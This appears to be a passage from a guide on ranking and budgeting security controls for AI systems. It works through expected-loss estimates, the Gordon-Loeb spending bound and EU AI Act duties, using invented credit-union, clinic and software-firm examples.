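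A sensible compromise is to use broad bands with numbers attached, such as "once in 10 to 100 years" and "$10,000 to $100,000". People can fill them in quickly and check them later. Murray and colleagues describe another group's method that uses bands spanning orders of magnitude. If fraud falls in a band ten times higher than poisoning and the controls cost about the same, the organisation can deal with fraud first without refining either estimate. It needs a simulation only when the bands overlap and the choice involves a lot of money. If the ranges still overlap after the simulation, it can choose the control that reduces both risks or is easier to reverse.

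### When past attacks mislead

Estimates from past losses assume that next year's attackers will be like last year's. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI is making software flaws faster to find and people easier to deceive on a large scale. Murray and colleagues' formula can account for such changes because they first estimate each part without AI and then estimate how much AI changes it. If AI doubled the number of attackers, tripled the attempts each one made and raised their chance of success by half, losses would be nine times as high.

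Small organisations may have the most misleading attack records. If a criminal needs $2,000 worth of time to prepare an attack on a small firm's AI assistant and would make $500 from it on average, he leaves the firm alone, so its record shows no attacks. If AI then cuts his preparation cost to $20, the attack becomes profitable, although nothing about the firm has changed. Years without an attack are therefore a poor guide to the firm's risk after the cost falls.

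AI will cut the cost of some attacks faster than others. A language model can write a hundred versions of a malicious email in minutes, but an attack that requires putting a sticker on a road sign or working in a radiology department still needs a person. An organisation should first raise its threat estimates for attacks that criminals can carry out remotely and repeat automatically.

It can also multiply those frequencies by ten and see whether the ranking changes. If the same control still comes first, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If the ranking changes, limits on damage may be safer than filters, which protect less when attackers can make many more attempts.

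### How much to spend in total

An organisation may also want to know whether its whole security budget is reasonable. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb found that, under certain assumptions, a firm should spend no more on security than about 37% of the loss it would expect without that spending.

The figure comes from diminishing returns. Let *ℓ* be the expected loss with no spending, *z* the amount spent, and *a* a measure of how quickly spending reduces the loss. In one of the two families of cases that Gordon and Loeb analysed, each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the loss that remains, so

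total cost = *z* + *ℓe*^(−*az*)

The total is lowest when the last dollar spent avoids exactly one dollar of loss. This happens when

*z* / *ℓ* = ln(*aℓ*) / (*aℓ*)

The right-hand side is at most 1/*e*, or about 0.368, for all values of *a* and *ℓ*. A firm with an expected loss of $120,000 should therefore spend at most about $44,000. Gordon and Loeb proved the same limit for their other family of cases.

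The 37% is a maximum, and the best amount is often much lower. If security is so effective that *aℓ* is 100, the firm should spend only 4.6% of the expected loss. If *aℓ* is 1 or less, security is so ineffective that the firm should spend nothing.

The assumptions often fail for AI:

| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Spending reduces risk smoothly, with diminishing returns | Many controls are all or nothing. A float switch that costs $5,000 a year and prevents $10,000 of damage is worth buying, though it costs 50% of the loss |
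| Enough spending brings the risk close to zero | No known control fully prevents prompt injection |
| The firm's spending doesn't affect how often attackers try | Fraudsters move to another bank when attacks stop paying |
| The firm cares only about its average loss | One large loss could bankrupt a small firm |
| The firm counts only its own losses | When a hospital's model leaks or fails, patients bear much of the harm |
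| The firm knows how much spending reduces the risk | Few AI controls have been on the market long enough for anyone to know this |

The rule that a firm should spend no more than about 37% of its expected loss on security does not always hold. In 2006 the computer scientist Jan Willemson showed that a firm could sometimes do better by spending more, even when spending reduces risk smoothly with diminishing returns.

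The rule still works as a rough check. A manager who proposes spending 80% of the expected loss should be able to give a good reason, such as avoiding bankruptcy or protecting patients.

### What the law requires anyway

The law requires some controls, however low they rank. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This includes, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality.

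The legal minimum can differ a lot from a ranking by financial loss. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. A bank might lose far more to evasion of its fraud model than to any attack on its credit model, yet Article 15 applies only to the credit model. This makes sense if the purpose is to protect people, because a manipulated model that wrongly refuses a customer a loan harms the customer even if the bank loses nothing.

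The bank should therefore set aside money for legal requirements first, then rank the other controls to decide how to spend the rest. If compliance costs $30,000 of a $100,000 budget, the bank has $70,000 to allocate by loss avoided. The ranking can still help with compliance, because Article 15 requires measures suited to the circumstances and risks rather than particular products. The bank can look for the cheapest control that meets the requirement, or one that also protects its fraud model.

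A firm isn't entitled to break these rules, even if risking a fine seems cheaper than complying. Developers that break them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms). The authorities can also order a firm to withdraw the system, which could cost more than the fine.

The EU has postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

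Most of the duties fall on the system's developer, which can be the bank itself if it builds its own credit model. A bank that buys a model has fewer duties, such as following the supplier's instructions and monitoring the model's performance. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that buys an older credit model in 2028 therefore can't assume it meets Article 15, and should ask the supplier to guarantee compliance in the contract.

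## A worked example: three organisations with small budgets

A credit union, a clinic and a small software firm each have $150,000 a year to protect their AI. The organisations and their figures are invented to show the method and are not suitable for a real budget. The cost of each control includes staff time and lost business as well as the purchase price.

### The credit union

The credit union screens payments and new accounts with a model that it retrains on its own records. Its staff also use an AI assistant that reads email and members' files. One successful evasion here means a gang finds a way past the screening model and uses that method until staff block it.

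| Attack | Successes per year | Loss per success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 4 | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Prompt injection | 0.2 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Data poisoning | 0.01 | $2 million | $20,000 |

The credit union is considering three controls:

| Control | Annual cost | Effect | Annual saving | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and transaction checks | $120,000 | Halve evasion | $300,000 | $2.50 |
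| Tighter assistant permissions | $30,000 | Cut injection by 60% | $60,000 | $2.00 |
| Checks on training data | $60,000 | Cut poisoning by 70% | $14,000 | $0.23 |

The organisation should buy the identity and transaction checks and the tighter permissions, which use up the budget and save $360,000 a year. The data checks wouldn't be worth buying with a larger budget either, because they cost $60,000 and would save only $20,000 even if they stopped all poisoning.

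A control can be good value and still leave more risk than the board will accept. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) gives a formula for the share of unsafe actions that an organisation must stop to stay within an annual loss limit:

share to stop = 1 − annual loss limit / annual loss without controls

If the board will accept losing $200,000 a year to evasion, the credit union has to stop 67% of it. The checks stop only half, so the board must either accept a loss of $300,000 or reduce it another way, such as by setting a lower payment limit for new accounts.

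### Testing the credit union's estimates

The credit union can work out how wrong an estimate would have to be before a control stopped paying for itself. The identity and transaction checks break even if evasion would otherwise cost $240,000 a year, 60% below the estimate of $600,000. If that estimate is right, the checks need to stop only 20% of the losses to break even.

Testing one estimate at a time can make a purchase look safer than it is. The checks still save $180,000 if evasion losses are 40% lower than expected, or if the checks stop only 30% of losses. If both happen, the checks save $108,000, which is less than they cost.

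For rare attacks, it helps to calculate how often the attack would have to succeed for the control to be worth buying:

break-even frequency = annual cost of control / (loss per success × share of attacks it stops)

For the data checks, this comes to about 0.043 a year, or once in 23 years. The credit union assumed once in 100 years.

*Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) used this method because the rate of terrorist attacks is so uncertain. It found that a second barrier in front of the cockpit door, costing $13.5 million a year for all US airliners, would pay for itself if there were more than one otherwise successful hijacking every 200 years. Air marshals cost $1.2 billion a year and would pay for themselves only if there were more than two such hijackings a year. Most people can judge whether that rate is plausible, even if they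 can't estimate the true one.

The credit union can do the same for poisoning. If poisoning succeeded once in 23 years, then each year about ten of every 230 similar credit unions would lose $2 million to it. Some of them might not recognise the cause, but so many large losses would probably have attracted attention.

The case for tighter permissions is weaker. They break even if prompt injection succeeds once in ten years, and the credit union assumed it would succeed once in five. But Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which analyses publicly reported security incidents, estimates that a financial firm has a 6.8% chance of a significant incident of any kind in a year. This is an upper estimate, because it covers only organisations with at least one incident on record. Even if prompt injection alone succeeded that often, the permissions would save about $20,000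 and cost $30,000.

The records end in 2024, when few firms had assistants that read their email, and they omit unreported leaks, so the true rate could be higher. Even without knowing that rate, the credit union could spend $10,000 on restricting access to the most sensitive files, then check the assistant's logs for attempted injections before paying for the rest. It needs good logs for this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an organisation can't know what controlling its AI agents is worth unless it can reconstruct what they did.

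Vendors can also exploit uncertain estimates. Schneier (2008), in *Security ROI*, imagines an embarrassing incident that would cost a company $20 million and has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, which justifies spending $2,000 to prevent it. If a vendor finds an analysis that puts the chance at one in 1,000, a product that costs ten times as much looks worthwhile. A company that sells data checks would only have to persuade the credit union that poisoning succeeds once in 20 years. Schneier advises buyers to use the vendor's method with their own numbers.

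### The clinic

The clinic trains a model on its own scans, and its staff use an assistant that can open patient files. Its largest expected loss is from an ordinary intrusion, such as ransomware.

| Attack | Successes per year | Loss per success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intrusion | 0.1 | $3 million | $300,000 |
| Leak through the assistant | 0.1 | $800,000 | $80,000 |
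| Data poisoning | 0.005 | $5 million | $25,000 |

One of its possible controls reduces all three losses. These are the savings if the clinic buys each control on its own:

| Control | Annual cost | Intrusion | Assistant leak | Poisoning | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower file permissions | $45,000 | 20% ($60,000) | 50% ($40,000) | 20% ($5,000) | $105,000 |
| Stronger logins and monitoring | $90,000 | 50% ($150,000) | – | – | $150,000 |
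| Checks on training data | $50,000 | – | – | 60% ($15,000) | $15,000 |

Narrower permissions save the clinic more per dollar than any other control on the list. They cost $45,000 and save $40,000 by reducing leaks through the assistant, which wouldn't justify them on its own. But they also limit what an intruder can copy or encrypt with one employee's login, and how many people can change the training data.

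After the clinic buys the permissions, intrusions cost it $240,000 a year instead of $300,000, so the logins save $120,000 instead of $150,000. Together the two controls cost $135,000 and save $225,000. The data checks would cost more than they save, and the remaining $15,000 wouldn't cover them.

This calculation assumes that the logins are just as effective against the intrusions that remain once the permissions are in place. On that assumption, the two controls together prevent 60% of intrusion losses.

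Stewart and Mueller combine layers of airport security in this way but warn that the layers may not be independent. If the clinic's two controls overlap so much that together they prevent only 50% of intrusion losses, the logins save another $90,000, which equals their cost.

The clinic's estimate for intrusions is close to published figures. The Cyentia Institute puts a healthcare organisation's chance of at least one incident in a year at 9.1%. Across all industries, the median loss for organisations with less than $100 million in revenue is $357,000, and one loss in 20 is above $9.1 million. If losses follow a lognormal distribution, the average is about $2.5 million. With these figures, the logins would again save about $90,000, so they would only just pay for themselves.

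Insurance claims suggest that very large losses are rarer. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), only 66 of 8,936 claims (0.7%) from companies with less than $2 billion in revenue reached $5 million. The figures probably differ because insurers see many small losses that seldom become public.

If the clinic's average loss from an intrusion were $600,000 instead of $3 million, the logins would save only $24,000 a year. The permissions would still save $57,000, mostly by preventing leaks through the assistant. A control that reduces several threats is less likely to waste money if one estimate is badly wrong.

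### The firm that sells one model

The software firm's model estimates repair costs from photos of damaged cars. The firm downloaded a general image model and fine-tuned it on confidential claims from insurers, who might leave if a privacy attack exposed their records.

| Attack | Successes per year | Loss per success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 0.3 | $1 million | $300,000 |
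| Poisoned base model | 0.02 | $1 million | $20,000 |
| Privacy attack | 0.05 | $400,000 | $20,000 |

It considers four controls:

| Control | Annual cost | Effect | Saving if bought alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query limits and checks on new accounts | $80,000 | Cut extraction by 50% and privacy attacks by 25% | $155,000 |
| Less precise estimates for customers | $40,000 | Cut extraction by 20% | $60,000 |
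| Tests of the base model | $15,000 | Cut losses from poisoning by 50% | $10,000 |
| Differential privacy | $60,000 | Cut privacy attacks by 80% | $16,000 |

The firm should buy only the query limits and account checks. Giving customers less precise estimates would be worthwhile on its own, but once the limits have halved extraction, doing so would save only $30,000 and cost $40,000 in lost sales. The firm can spend the remaining $70,000 on improving its model, so that any copy becomes outdated sooner.

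The limits pay for themselves if extraction would otherwise succeed at least 0.15 times a year, or about once in seven years. The firm assumed about once in three years, but this assumption is hard to check because the firm may never find out that someone has copied its model.

*Input threats*, guidance from the security non-profit OWASP, recommends query limits against extraction, evasion, prompt injection and membership inference. At one query a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week, which gives staff time to notice it.

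A rival that needs 50,000 estimates would take 250 days to collect them with one account limited to 200 a day, but only 25 days with ten accounts, so the firm also needs the account checks.

Account checks can also deter a rival by making it more likely that the firm catches it. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* gives a formula for people who weigh the gains from abusing an AI system against the penalty. If abuse pays *G*, honest use pays *T* and getting caught costs *C*, abuse is worthwhile only when the chance of getting caught is below

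(*G* − *T*) / (*G* + *C*)

Suppose a rival would gain $200,000 from a copy and $50,000 from using the service honestly, and would lose $100,000 if the firm caught and sued it. A chance of getting caught above 50% would deter it. If the rival is abroad and the firm can't sue it, *C* is zero and the figure rises to 75%.

Some controls make other attacks easier. The firm might use adversarial training to stop garages from getting higher estimates by altering photos. But *Amulet* warns that adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to privacy attacks, and that defences often have such side effects because they change how much a model memorises its training data. If successful privacy attacks became 50% more frequent, the firm's expected loss from them would rise from $20,000 to $30,000. It should count the extra $10,000 as part of the cost of adversarial training.

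### Harm that other people pay for

The clinic's $5 million estimate for a successful poisoning covers its own costs, such as lawsuits and retraining the model. It doesn't include the harm to patients whose cancers the model misses, unless they find out and win compensation.

Counting uncompensated harm to patients could make the data checks worth buying. After the clinic narrows its file permissions, the checks would prevent 60% of the remaining poisoning losses. They would justify their cost if each poisoning did more than about $16 million of this harm. US government agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so two deaths per poisoning would be enough.

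Buying all three controls would cost the clinic $185,000, which is $35,000 more than its budget. It has no financial reason to find the extra money, because most of the benefit would go to patients. A regulator could require the checks, or the clinic's owners could decide to pay for them anyway.

Harm to others could also settle the credit union's decision about permissions. If a leak cost members $500,000 in addition to the credit union's own $500,000, the permissions would prevent about $41,000 of harm a year even at the lower frequency of 6.8%, which is more than the $30,000 they cost.

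Public loss figures are little help in estimating such harm. The Cyentia Institute notes that its figures mostly cover direct costs to the organisation, such as incident response, lost revenue and lawsuits.

### Rare losses that could close an organisation

The clinic and the software firm each expect to lose an average of $300,000 a year, the clinic to intrusions and the firm to extraction. But the clinic would lose $3 million about once every ten years, while the firm would lose $1 million about once every three.

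Without new controls, the clinic has a 65% chance of at least one intrusion in ten years. Stronger logins that halve the frequency of intrusions would lower that chance to 40%. If the clinic has only $1 million in reserve, a typical $3 million loss could close it. The $120,000 it expects to save with the logins doesn't include the value of staying open.

Stewart and Mueller explain that governments and large companies can usually base decisions on average losses because they can absorb a bad year, but an individual may face a loss they can't bear. A small clinic is closer to the individual. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats expected loss as a lower bound on the cost of security risk for organisations with ordinary attitudes to risk.

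The clinic should therefore compare its largest plausible losses with its reserves, as well as ranking controls by average savings. It can consider insurance for losses it couldn't survive. Suppose its remaining $15,000 could insure it against losses above $5 million. If such a loss happened once in 500 years and the insurer paid $4 million each time, the average payout would be $8,000 a year. The policy would cost $7,000 a year more than that, so it would fail the test the clinic used for its other controls. It could still be worth buying if it would keep the clinic open after such a loss. Insurers often require strong logins before they offer cover, which would give the clinic another reason to buy them.
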